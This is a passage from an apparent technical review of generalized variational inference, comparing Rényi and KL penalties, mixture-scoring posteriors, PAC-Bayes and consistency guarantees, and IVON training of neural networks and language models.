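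In practice, the optimisation chooses s together with m, so it can avoid the Rényi penalty by widening the posterior. The table shows the best normal posterior for the mean of ten observations with variance 1, when their average is 3 and when it is 30. Without a prior, the posterior would be centred on the average with a standard deviation of 0.32.

| Penalty | Mean, if the data average 3 | Standard deviation | Mean, if the data average 30 | Standard deviation |
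|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 2.73 | 0.30 | 27.3 | 0.30 |
| KL doubled | 2.50 | 0.41 | 25.0 | 0.41 |
| KL halved | 2.86 | 0.22 | 28.6 | 0.22 |
| Rényi, α = 0.5 | 2.62 | 0.60 | 29.5 | 3.5 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 2.85 | 0.20 | 28.6 | 0.05 |

The claim holds when the data average 30. The KL posterior is too narrow, and its mean is nine posterior standard deviations from the data average. With α = 0.5, the posterior mean is close to 30, but the posterior is too wide, with a standard deviation 11 times what ten observations would justify. When the data average 3, the prior is bad but not absurd, and α = 0.5 puts the mean further from the data average than the KL divergence does. The posterior is still wide enough that the data average is within one standard deviation of its mean.

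For α = 0.5, the change happens when the data average is about √(2n) prior standard deviations from the prior mean, which is about 5 with ten observations and 45 with 1,000. A network weight that the data determine well is unlikely to be that far from zero, so α = 0.5 should usually make the prior more influential in a network.

When the posterior is narrow, the Rényi divergence is also close to the KL divergence divided by α, apart from a constant. With 1,000 observations that average 3, setting α = 0.5 and doubling the KL divergence both give a posterior mean of 2.994 and a standard deviation of 0.045. So α then has the same effect as the learning rate w.

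A theorem in the paper supports the same conclusion for α above 1. It shows that, up to a constant, the GVI objective is at least 1/α times the standard variational objective with a learning rate of α. For α below 1, the corresponding bound comes from adding and subtracting the KL divergence, so it cannot explain any robustness.

### Why the published simulations favour small α

In Knoblauch and colleagues' regression simulations, the posterior was robust to a badly chosen prior when α was below 1 and more sensitive to the prior when α was above 1. Each simulation used 25 observations and two strongly correlated predictors, with priors centred at various distances from the true slopes.

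The regression differs from the network experiments in its prior. In the regression, the noise variance σ² is unknown, and the prior variance of the slopes is proportional to it. Averaging over σ² gives the prior on the slopes heavier tails than a normal distribution. If only the posterior mean of the slopes changes, the penalty for α below 1 grows with the logarithm of its distance from the prior mean, while the KL penalty grows with the square of that distance. For α above 1, the penalty becomes infinite at a finite distance. The network experiments use normal priors with a fixed variance, so all three penalties grow with the square of the distance.

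This resolves an apparent contradiction in the paper. In the appendix, Knoblauch and colleagues explain that α above 1 limits how far the posterior can move from the prior. In the main text, they attribute the better predictions of networks with α above 1 to ignoring more of the prior. Each explanation fits the prior used in that experiment. They also state that the Rényi divergence never exceeds the KL divergence for α above 1, which is true for a normal posterior narrower than a normal prior, but not in general. With α = 2, for example, the Rényi divergence is infinite once the posterior variance reaches twice the prior variance.

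A small α can also correct posteriors that are too narrow because the family treats the parameters as independent. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the best independent posterior gives each slope a standard deviation only about 44 per cent of the correct value. Lowering α widens the posterior, but if the prior is normal with a fixed variance, it usually also increases the prior's influence, so correcting the width can make a bad prior more harmful.

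Other divergences can fail more severely. The ordinary α-divergence, a close relative of Rényi's without the logarithm, cannot exceed 1/[α(1 − α)] for α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5 the limit is 4, so the penalty is at most 4 however far the posterior moves from the prior or however narrow it becomes. In the regression with 25 observations, Knoblauch and colleagues found that the posterior shrank almost to a single point at the maximum-likelihood estimate. This stopped the prior from distorting the answer but also removed almost all the uncertainty. In contrast, a β-divergence from the prior with β above 1 gave posteriors whose width hardly depended on the prior.

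### What happened in neural networks

Knoblauch and colleagues compared the Rényi penalty with standard variational inference and two forms of discrepancy variational inference (DVI) on their 50-unit regression networks. The prior and the approximate posterior both treated the weights as independent normal variables, and the loss was the usual negative log likelihood. One of the DVI methods came from *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (Li and Turner, 2016). Knoblauch and colleagues reused that paper's code, data sets and settings so that only the objective differed.

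The data came from the UCI repository, a public collection of small and medium-sized data sets. Knoblauch and colleagues made 50 random splits of each data set, with 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing. They trained for 500 passes through the data and averaged predictions over 100 draws from the posterior. They measured the root mean squared error, which depends only on the centre of the prediction, and the negative log likelihood, which also depends on its spread.

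On most data sets, values of α above 1 improved on standard variational inference by both measures, but the improvement levelled off and then reversed as α grew. The worst setting on these data sets was α = 0.5, the value that was supposed to protect against a bad prior. It was also the only GVI setting in the experiment that gave wider posteriors than standard variational inference.

The one-parameter calculation predicts this for narrow posteriors under a normal prior. A large α shrinks the posterior towards a single network, so the decline at large α suggests that some uncertainty about the weights is useful.

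The experiment doesn't establish that the prior was the problem, because raising α both weakens the prior's influence and narrows the posterior, and either could improve predictions. As with the cold posterior effect, the narrowing may help only because it corrects a poor approximation. The network experiment also did not include a comparison with a reweighted KL divergence, which would have shown whether the Rényi form itself matters.

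Three further data sets gave a less consistent picture:

- On kin8mn, simulated data about a robot arm, GVI with α above 1 was at least as good as standard variational inference, but the DVI methods were clearly better than both.
- On data about naval propulsion, the DVI methods could do very badly.
- On wine quality, the best α was around 1, and no method was clearly ahead.

Knoblauch and colleagues also combined robust losses with different divergences on four data sets. On all four, a robust loss with the ordinary KL divergence gave the lowest squared error. The Rényi divergence improved the log likelihood on the Boston housing and concrete data but worsened it on the yacht data. Changing the loss was therefore more reliable than changing the divergence, at least for point predictions.

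An analyst also has to choose α, and Knoblauch and colleagues offer only rules of thumb. *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) lists other choices the analyst already faces, including the weight on the prior, the prior's parameters and the number of random draws. The analyst can use held-out data to choose α, but this favors values that predict similar data well, and those values may not give accurate estimates of uncertainty.

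### Deep Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel determines how smooth the functions are and how much they vary. A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes in layers, with each layer's output used as the next layer's input.

Because the software usually tunes the kernels to the data during fitting, Knoblauch and colleagues expected the prior to be better than in a neural network, and a new divergence to help less. They tried the Rényi divergence with α = 0.5 in the last layer of a three-layer model and kept the KL divergence in the others. As they expected, the change made little difference or did harm.

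Here they did test a reweighted KL divergence. With the log score, halving the KL term improved both measures on every data set, and doubling it worsened both. They take this as evidence that the prior was probably wrong despite the tuning. The result could also mean that the approximation was too diffuse. With robust losses, neither change helped consistently.

Changing the loss helped much more. In their main experiment, Knoblauch and colleagues replaced the log score with the γ loss, with γ = 1.01 and 1.05, and again tested on 50 random splits of each data set. The γ loss predicted better than the log score on most data sets, and γ = 1.01 generally did at least as well as γ = 1.05. Adding layers usually improved predictions under the γ loss but worsened them under the log score.

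Nobody had added outliers to these data, so the improvement needs another explanation. Knoblauch and colleagues suggest that large parts of the hidden layers carry no useful information and the robust loss reduces their influence. The result with more layers fits this suggestion, but they did not test it directly. They also warn against choosing γ by minimising the GVI objective. Different values of γ put the loss on different scales, so the optimiser would push γ towards 1 or infinity regardless of which value makes the model robust to bad data.

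### Putting the prior on functions

An analyst can state a prior on the functions that the network represents instead of weakening a bad prior on its weights. An expert who knows nothing about individual weights may still know roughly how smooth the function should be or how large its values can get.

The KL divergence is hard to use for this purpose because it is often infinite between distributions over functions. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian process, and the posterior is the same process with every standard deviation 10 per cent larger. Each independent direction in which the functions can vary adds about 0.01 to the KL divergence, and a typical Gaussian process has infinitely many such directions, so the total is infinite. The Rényi divergence is also infinite in this example.

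Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, avoid this problem by changing D to the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, this distance from the prior is finite and equals a tenth of the typical size of a function drawn from it. Their method, Gaussian Wasserstein inference, includes a deep network in the approximate posterior to make flexible predictions and uses a Gaussian process to express uncertainty. The analyst never has to state a prior on the network's weights. The method achieved the best results at the time on several benchmark data sets.

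*Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) keeps the Bayesian objective and instead improves the computation. Its algorithm is a form of gradient descent over probability distributions on functions. The analyst has to specify the space of functions explicitly, whereas ordinary Gaussian process methods need only the function's values at a finite number of inputs.

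A prior on functions can still be wrong. For example, a kernel that favours smooth functions is a poor choice for an outcome that jumps at a threshold, and a small data set may not correct the error. But an expert can look at functions drawn from the prior and reject implausible ones, which is hardly possible with a list of weights. Like many losses, the Wasserstein distance depends on the units of the outcome, so the analyst must still decide how heavily to weight it.

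## Is it better to judge the averaged prediction than single parameters?

Nearly all the posteriors described so far score one parameter value at a time and then average the scores. With enough data, such a posterior narrows around the parameter with the lowest average loss, so the analyst predicts from that parameter alone. This is a problem if no single parameter predicts well but a mixture of several does. McLatchie and colleagues showed that their result on tempering also covers generalized posteriors, as long as the posterior concentrates.

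Suppose the model is N(θ, 1), a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. Half the data come from N(−2, 1) and half from N(2, 1). The data average about 0, so the posterior concentrates near θ = 0. After 1,000 observations the posterior's standard deviation is 0.03, and the averaged prediction is practically N(0, 1). It puts 68 per cent of its probability between −1 and 1, where only 16 per cent of the data fall. An equal mixture of the predictions from θ = −2 and θ = 2 would match the distribution of the data exactly.

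A robust loss doesn't solve this. With β = 1.25, the posterior still concentrates at 0. With β = 1.5, two parameters, near −1.55 and 1.55, are equally good, and in a large sample the posterior usually concentrates near one of them and fits the other cluster poorly.

### The Jensen gap

As the SafeBayes example showed, averaging the log scores of several parameters is not the same as scoring their averaged prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged prediction never has the higher score:

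−log E_q[p(y | θ)] ≤ E_q[−log p(y | θ)]

The difference between the two sides is the Jensen gap. It is zero only if all the parameters in q give the observation the same probability. The table shows both sides, averaged over the two-cluster data. Lower scores are better.

| Distribution over θ | Average of the log scores | Log score of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
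| Half on −2, half on 2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |
| Normal with mean 0 and variance 4 | 5.42 | 2.22 |

Bayes' rule and standard variational inference minimise the average of the scores (middle column) plus a KL term that fades as data accumulate. In this model, giving q a variance of v always adds v/2 to that average, so the average is lowest when q puts all its mass on a single point. The last row shows that a very wide posterior would predict almost as well as the two-point mixture, even though its width raises the average of the scores. Its prediction would still peak at 0.

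Masegosa (2019) stated in *Learning under Model Misspecification* that the best single parameter also gives the best averaged prediction if and only if no mixture is closer to the truth in KL divergence. A correct model meets this condition because its best parameter has a divergence of zero.

### Objectives that score the mixture

Masegosa's remedy keeps the average log score and subtracts a reward for disagreement among the parameters:

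E_q[−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | θ)] − V(q) + KL(q ‖ p(θ))/n

V is the average, over observations, of the variance of p(yᵢ | θ) under q divided by twice the square of the largest density that any θ gives that observation. Subtracting V still leaves an upper bound on the score of the averaged prediction, provided the densities have an upper limit.

The tighter bound does not always rule out solutions that use a single parameter, although Masegosa argues that it does. V is at most 1/8, but the Jensen gap can be arbitrarily large. For the two-point mixture above, V is 0.07 and the gap is 3.37. In the N(θ, 1) model, giving q a variance of v adds 0.5v to the bound, and V offsets less than 0.19v of this, so with unlimited data the minimiser is a single parameter whatever the data distribution. Masegosa also offers a version with a larger variance term, but that term stays below 1.

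Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, instead take m draws θ₁, …, θₘ from q and average their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

−(1/n) Σᵢ E[log (1/m) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | θⱼ)] + KL(q ‖ p(θ))/(wn)

With m = 1 and w = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian objective. Raising m lowers the first term towards the score of the full mixture. For the half-and-half mixture, the term falls from 5.42 with one draw to 3.74 with two, 2.93 with three and about 2.1 with ten. The single parameter θ = 0 scores 3.42 at every m, so the mixture scores better only with three or more draws. The change takes one line of code in existing variational software.

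McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, score the full mixture P_q(y) = E_q[p(y | θ)] and search over all distributions q:

(λ/n) Σᵢ S(P_q, yᵢ) + KL(q ‖ p(θ))

S can be any proper scoring rule, such as the log score or the squared MMD. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is lowest when the prediction is the true distribution. Knoblauch, who helped develop GVI, is a co-author.

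*Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD* (Shen, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the MMD version to deterministic scientific models, such as differential equations. Random draws give an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD, but the logarithm of a sampled average is biased. Both versions need the KL term, because without it q tends to break up into isolated points that each explain one or a few observations.

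### What the theorems guarantee

Morningstar and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected log score of the averaged prediction on new data is at most their objective plus a slack term that doesn't depend on q. Minimising the objective therefore also minimises the bound.

The bound itself can be very loose. If s limits how much the log likelihood varies across observations, for every parameter the prior allows, they show that the slack is at most

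s²wm/2 + [1 + 1/(wm)] log m

With s = w = 1, this limit is 0.5 for one draw and 7.5 for ten, however many observations there are. In the two-cluster example, the best mixture improves on the best single parameter by only 1.37. No such s exists for a normal model whose mean can take any value. Morningstar and colleagues accept that the slack grows with m and do not recommend letting m go to infinity.

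McLatchie and colleagues compare their method with the generalized posterior built from the same score. They assume independent data, a prior with enough mass near the best solution, and a weight λ of about √n. The expected divergence between their method's prediction and the truth then exceeds that of the best mixture by at most order log(n)/√n. (For the log score, this rate requires extra conditions.) If some mixture predicts better than any single parameter, their method predicts strictly better than the generalized posterior once n is large enough. The required n depends on the size of the mixture's advantage, which the analyst doesn't know.

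If some mixture reproduces the truth exactly, as in the two-cluster example, the divergence goes to zero. With the log score, the prediction intervals then approach their nominal coverage.

### How much predictions improve

Morningstar and colleagues fitted the N(θ, 1) model to five observations drawn from two clusters. The clusters had standard deviation 2, were centred 8 apart, and held 30 and 70 per cent of the probability. The KL divergence from the truth was 9.6 bits for ordinary Bayes and 0.38 bits for their method in the limit of many draws. With unlimited data, ordinary Bayes would do slightly worse, at 10 bits.

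They also trained a small three-layer network with 40 hidden units on 10,000 simulated points, using a normal likelihood with fixed variance. The table gives the KL divergence between the true distribution and the prediction.

| Fault in the model | Standard variational inference | Masegosa's larger variance term | PAC^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance too low | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise varies, but the model assumes it is constant | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
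| Outcomes form two branches, but the model assumes one | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

A limited reward for disagreement is not enough to produce two well-separated branches, which would explain why Masegosa's method did so poorly in the last row. The divergence of standard variational inference in that problem stayed at 14.19 even with a more flexible family for q.

Morningstar and colleagues designed these faults so that a mixture could repair them. Their results on real images are more modest. They trained networks to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half, treating pixels as independent. Predictions improved quickly as m rose, then levelled off or got worse as m approached the number of images in a training batch. Masegosa ran similar tests with 20 hidden units and generally beat standard variational inference, except in classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, where no variational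 method beat a single network.

McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness and colour, using a regression with 21 parameters. The true distribution has a long tail of distant objects, and the ordinary posterior's intervals were consistently too narrow at nominal levels above 90 per cent. Their method had far better coverage and a far better log score on held-out data.

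Scoring the averaged prediction suits scientific models, because researchers may need equations they know are simplified. Shen and colleagues describe a cell signalling model in which both Bayesian and generalized posteriors led to overconfidence about a drug's effect. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, added adjustable corrections to the equations for a contaminant moving through porous ground. Scoring the averaged prediction gave them better uncertainty estimates and less biased parameters than standard inference.

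### Why the Rule of Three does not cover these objectives

The Rule of Three averages a loss ℓ(θ, y) over q, so the loss of an equal mixture must be the average of its components' losses. In the two-cluster example, θ = −2 and θ = 2 each score 5.42, but their equal mixture scores 2.05. No loss defined for single parameters can produce that result. Masegosa calls the variance method a generalized variational method, but its reward depends on pairs of parameters, so it also falls outside the rule.

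One consequence is that the posterior has no explicit formula. With the log score, it satisfies

q(θ) ∝ p(θ) exp{(λ/n) Σᵢ p(yᵢ | θ)/P_q(yᵢ)}

where q also appears on the right, inside P_q. Each observation supports the parameters that make it more probable than the current mixture does. An observation that is impossible under θ adds zero to the sum, so it cannot rule θ out as it would under Bayes' rule. This is how −2 and 2 can both keep half the weight.

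The analyst cannot update this posterior from a new observation alone, so the method is not coherent in Bissiri and colleagues' sense. It also takes a lot of computation, because McLatchie and colleagues simulate many copies of the parameters at once. At each step, a copy moves towards values that better explain the observations the other copies predict badly, and the prior and random noise also shift it. They used 32 copies for the one-parameter normal model and 256 for the redshift regression, and they concede that simple implementations are infeasible in high dimensions. PAC^m takes less computation because it fits a parameterised family, but it must evaluate the network m times for each observation.

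Judging the averaged prediction also changes what the posterior means. McLatchie and colleagues interpret a parameter's weight as roughly the share of the data that it describes best. In the two-cluster example, half the weight on θ = 2 then means that 2 best describes about half the data, not that it has an even chance of being the right value for the whole population. The difference matters when predicting several observations together. If an analyst draws one θ and uses it to simulate two new observations, they will have opposite signs about 4 per cent of the time, compared with half the time in the real data. The objective scores observations one by one, so the analyst has to draw a new θ for each.

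An explicit two-component model would avoid this confusion, and Morningstar and colleagues found that it works well when the analyst knows there are two components. But it doubles the number of means to learn, which is a heavy burden in a large network. The analyst would also need priors for the number of components and their weights.

### The price when the model is correct

If the model is correct, the best mixture is the single true parameter, and McLatchie and colleagues proved that their posterior converges to it. Any loss in predictive accuracy relative to the generalized posterior is at most of order log(n)/√n.

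The parameter estimates are affected more. McLatchie and colleagues give a convergence rate of n^(−1/4) for regular models, compared with the usual n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four. They attribute this to the weight λ ≈ √n, which slows generalized posteriors in the same way.

In the normal model, scoring the mixture makes the posterior wider still. A variance of v in q turns the prediction N(0, 1) into N(0, 1 + v), which worsens its log score by only about v²/4, so narrowing q improves the score very little. With 10,000 observations from N(0, 1) and a wide prior, the ordinary posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01. Scoring the mixture gives about 0.1 with λ = n and about 0.32 with λ = √n. With λ = √n, the log score is still only about 0.002 worse than the best possible, but the interval for θ is 32 times as wide as the ordinary posterior's.

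### Reading the spread as a sign of misspecification

The posterior narrows to a point under a correct model, so spread that remains in a large sample suggests that the model is false. McLatchie and colleagues note that earlier papers suggested using spread this way on heuristic grounds, and they present their convergence results as a firmer basis for it. For the N(θ, 1) model with the log score, one can work out the posterior's limit as data accumulate.

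| True distribution | Limiting posterior for θ | Is the model correct? |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | All weight on 0 | Yes |
| N(0, 4) | N(0, 3) | No, it understates the noise |
| N(0, 0.25) | All weight on 0 | No, it overstates the noise |
| Half N(−2, 1), half N(2, 1) | Half on −2, half on 2 | No, it misses a group |
| 95% N(0, 1), 5% N(10, 1) | 95% on 0, 5% on 10 | No, it leaves out the outliers |

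The third row shows that a narrow posterior doesn't prove the model correct. Mixing normal distributions can only widen the prediction, so the method cannot detect noise that is smaller than the model assumes. Some spread, like the 0.32 above, is expected in a finite sample even when the model is correct. An analyst could estimate how much by running the method on data simulated from the model.

The posterior's spread also doesn't identify what is wrong with the model. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, with distance as the only predictor. The posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. But each record is a single hit or miss, so the data determine only the average success rate at each distance. A single group whose success rate follows a curve other than the logistic one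 would produce the same records. For house prices in 506 Boston districts, the posterior again had two peaks, and the smaller one reflected a group of districts with very high prices. The data set records every price above $50,000 as $50,000, so that group is partly a product of this cap.

For contaminated data, the second peak can be useful because it separates the outliers from the rest. But the averaged prediction still includes them, which is wrong if they are instrument errors. McLatchie and colleagues expect a robust score such as the MMD to recover roughly the posterior for the good data, and the log score to behave very differently. But their own theorem implies that if the model can also reproduce the bad data, as in the last row of the table, every proper score eventually leads to the same prediction, with 5 per cent of its probability around 10.

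## Do the theorems apply to large neural networks?

The most general guarantee for GVI is a consistency theorem. Knoblauch (2019), in *Frequentist Consistency of Generalized Variational Inference*, proved that the GVI posterior concentrates on θ⋆ as data accumulate, for nearly any choice of loss, divergence and family. Here θ⋆ is the parameter value with the lowest average loss under the distribution that produced the data.

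The reason is the same as for Bayes' rule. As n grows, the average loss approaches its expected value, while the divergence from the prior, divided by n, goes to zero. Most of the proof shows that the minimisers converge when the objectives do.

The theorem holds even if the model is false, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, since θ⋆ can be far from the right answer if the loss isn't robust. It also gives no rate of convergence, so an analyst can't use it to work out how much data is enough.

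### Checking the conditions

| Condition | Does a large network meet it? |
|---|---|
| The average loss approaches a fixed expected value | Usually, if the data come from a fixed source |
| Exactly one parameter value has the lowest expected loss | No |
| The expected loss grows without limit as the weights grow, or the weights have a limit | Only if the analyst limits the weights |
| The prior has a finite expected loss | Usually |
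| The family can shrink onto any parameter value | Yes, for independent normals |
| The posterior is the exact minimiser of the objective | Nobody can check |

The first condition is easy to meet when the data are independent, but independence isn't required. Web text full of repeated and related sentences may still meet it. Dependent data must also satisfy a further technical condition, which always holds for losses with an upper limit. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model generates its own training data, so the source of the data changes whenever the posterior does.

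The condition on the prior is very weak. The regression network with 751 weights has a standard normal prior that favours outputs far larger than the data. Its squared error averages about 360 under that prior, compared with 1 for always predicting the mean. The prior still satisfies the condition because this average is finite.

Rectified linear units violate the third condition. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by 1,000 and dividing the weights out of it by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the weights can grow without limit while the loss stays the same. No setting of the weights is uniquely best, because rescaling them this way or renumbering the hidden units gives another setting that makes the same predictions.

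If we limit the weights and drop the assumption that the best setting is unique, the same argument should still show that the posterior moves towards the set of best settings. That would be enough for prediction if all the best settings make the same predictions. But it wouldn't show how the posterior spreads over the set, so we still wouldn't know how to interpret its uncertainty.

### When many settings make the same predictions

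A simple example is a network with two weights, a and b, that predicts the number ab. The observations have mean 1 and variance 1, and each weight has a standard normal prior. The best-fitting weights are the pairs with ab = 1, which form a curve with two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

With unlimited data, the exact posterior determines the product but still spreads along the curve. On the positive branch, a lies between about 0.44 and 2.3 with 95 per cent probability, however many observations there are. The normal approximation from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem fails here because it uses the inverse of V, the curvature at the best parameter. V has no inverse because the curvature is zero along the curve.

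Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the curvature with a measure of how much of the parameter space gives good predictions. For small ε, the prior probability of parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^c. The exponent c, called the real log canonical threshold, is half the number of parameters in an ordinary model and can be much smaller in a singular one. In the two-weight network, c is 1/2 instead of 1 because only the product of the weights affects the predictions.

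An independent normal for each weight handles this example badly because it cannot follow a curve and instead settles around (1, 1) or (−1, −1). With 10,000 observations, it gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.01, while the exact posterior standard deviation of a is 0.48 on the positive branch. Yet its prediction is too uncertain, since the product has a standard deviation of 0.014 when 0.010 is correct. An analyst therefore can't infer low uncertainty in the predictions from low uncertainty in the weights, or the reverse.

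### Bounds that hold for a false model

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the error on new data without assuming that the prior or the likelihood is true. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1, as classification errors do, and the n observations are independent draws from one source. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, cite a bound that David McAllester proved in 1999. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution q over the parameters satisfies

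E_q[R(θ)] ≤ E_q[Rₙ(θ)] + √{[KL(q ‖ p(θ)) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8] / (2n − 1)}

Here R is the expected loss on new data and Rₙ is the average training loss. The prior can be any distribution, but the analyst must fix it before seeing the data. A poor prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

The table gives the bound for a classifier with 50,000 training images, a training error of 2 per cent and δ = 0.05.

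| KL divergence from the prior | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 9.3% |
| 5,000 | 24.4% |
| 50,000 | 72.7% |
| 100,000 | Over 100%, so the bound is vacuous |

The bound becomes vacuous once the KL divergence exceeds about twice the number of observations. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million weights, trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, that limit is a divergence of 0.1 per weight. Fixing each weight to within a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation alone adds 4.1 per weight to the divergence.

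Useful bounds for large networks therefore rely on compression. If the prior favours networks with short descriptions, the KL divergence is at most about 0.69 per bit of description, so a network for ImageNet must fit into roughly 460 kilobytes for the bound to be non-vacuous. Zhou and colleagues obtained such a bound in 2019. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues extended the approach to language models, first with nearly a billion parameters and later with 70 billion. These bounds apply to the compressed model rather than the original. The bound for 70 billion parameters also covers only next-token prediction in contexts taken from the training text, not in new documents.

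Wang and Yang start from the geometry of the model instead. They bound the average excess loss, meaning the loss above that of the best parameter, under a Gibbs posterior with learning rate w. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

2/[(1 − wL/2) w n] · [c log n + log(2/δ) + constant]

L measures how variable the loss is, and w must be small enough. Wang and Yang show that for networks of rectified linear units, c is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function, however large the fitted network is.

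This would explain why a network with far more weights than observations can still predict well, but the error bound is weak. Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the noise variance is 1, and a network with 751 weights would suffice. Even with the best choice of w, the c log n term limits the squared error only to 0.75 after a million observations, while always predicting zero gives an error of at most 1. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, which may grow with the size of the fitted network. It also requires a learning rate below 0.056 on the squared error, whereas ordinary Bayes would use 0.5.

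More importantly, the result for networks assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true function. The general bound doesn't assume this, but it requires the variance of the excess loss to be small whenever its average is small. Parameters that tie for the lowest average loss must then have the same loss on every observation. This holds for copies of a network that differ only in how their units are numbered, but not for the fair coin with candidate values 1/4 and 3/4, because the two values give different losses on every toss.

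All of these bounds are for data from the same source as the training data. If 5 per cent of the training labels are wrong at random, the bounds limit the error on new data with the same share of wrong labels. The error on the correctly labelled part of that data is at most the bound divided by 0.95, so a bound of 24.4 per cent becomes 25.7 per cent. A low training error and a KL divergence that isn't too large are enough for this, without a robust loss.

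The argument fails if someone picks the bad examples after inspecting the good ones, because the data are then no longer independent draws. A limit on the average error also guarantees little about rare inputs. If a type of input makes up one in 10,000 of the data, the model can get every input of that type wrong and add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate.

### What independent weights can express

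Most large-scale work gives each weight its own independent normal distribution, which doubles the number of quantities to learn. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) describes a common belief that such methods cannot be both accurate and well calibrated, and cites several theoretical papers that encouraged this belief.

Two of those papers found problems with the family itself. Foong and colleagues (2020) studied networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. They proved that, for certain arrangements of the inputs, an independent posterior cannot give confident predictions for two groups of inputs and much less certain ones in between. A second hidden layer removes this limit in principle. Coker and colleagues (2022) proved that in very wide networks with certain activation functions, the best independent posterior gives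 the same predictions as the prior, whatever the data. A better optimiser would not help in that case, because the exact minimiser has this fault.

Training also may not reach the minimiser. The theorems about GVI describe the exact minimiser, so they don't strictly apply to any network trained with gradient-based methods.

Deep ensembles avoid the parameterised family. The analyst trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues showed in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023) that this is a form of generalized inference with no divergence term. The expected loss E_q[ℓ] is convex over the space of all distributions q, even if ℓ is not convex in the weights. Following its gradient in that space moves each draw from q down the loss separately, as training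 does with each member of an ensemble.

An ensemble doesn't usually reach the minimum of that objective, because each member stops in the valley where it started. Suppose a network's loss has two valleys, with average losses of 0.1 and 0.2 per observation, and 70 per cent of starting points lie in the worse one. About 70 per cent of the members will end up there, however much data the analyst collects. With 1,000 observations, a Gibbs posterior would put about e¹⁰⁰ times as much probability on the better valley as on the worse one, if the prior gave them equal probability. Adding the KL term to the objective adds random noise to each member's path. The noise lets members leave a valley, and the ensemble then converges to the Gibbs posterior.

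Different starting points give an ensemble variety that an independent normal lacks, which may be why ensembles often predict well. They do not protect against bad data. For the sample with 95 good points and five bad ones, the log score has a single minimum, so every member of the ensemble converges to 0.5 and the ensemble shows no uncertainty.

### Variational training of language models

The main practical advance is an optimiser that Shen and colleagues call IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It minimises

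λ E_q[average loss] + KL(q ‖ p(θ))

where λ is the effective sample size. Setting λ to n gives the ordinary weighting, and a larger λ corresponds to a learning rate w of λ/n. Each weight has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a value for every weight from its current normal distribution.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on a small batch of data at the drawn weights.
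3. Multiply each weight's gradient by (drawn value − m)/s². On average this estimates the curvature, because a loss that curves upwards has a larger gradient above m than below it.
4. Update running averages of the gradient and of the curvature h, with a correction that keeps h positive.
5. Move m against the averaged gradient, divided by h, with a slight pull towards zero from the prior. Set s to 1/√(λh), after adding a small constant to h.

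The steps closely resemble those of Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, and one draw per step is often enough, so the method needs nearly the same amount of computation as Adam.

Shen and colleagues trained a 773-million-parameter GPT-2 language model from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability, was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.5 per cent with IVON, 75.2 per cent with AdamW and 76.6 per cent with plain gradient descent.

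Most of the improvement in accuracy on ImageNet seems to have come from training with noisy weights, since predictions from the posterior means alone were 77.3 per cent accurate. Averaging predictions over 64 draws from the posterior mainly improved calibration, the agreement between the network's confidence and its accuracy. The average gap between the two was 3.8 percentage points for plain gradient descent, 3.5 for the means alone and 2.2 with averaging.

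*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) applied IVON to fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. The posterior therefore covers only the correction. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) used IVON for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The table lists the main results.

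| Model and task | Parameters | Usual method | With IVON | Effective sample size λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | 773 million | Perplexity 13.0 | 12.6 | n |
| Llama 3.2, six sets of commonsense questions | 3 billion | 79.5% correct | 80.8% | 500,000 to 1 million |
| OLMo 3, six mathematics tests | 7 billion | 43.0% correct | 44.0% | 1 billion |
| Qwen2.5-Math, the same tests | 7 billion | 45.4% correct | 46.9% | 10 billion |

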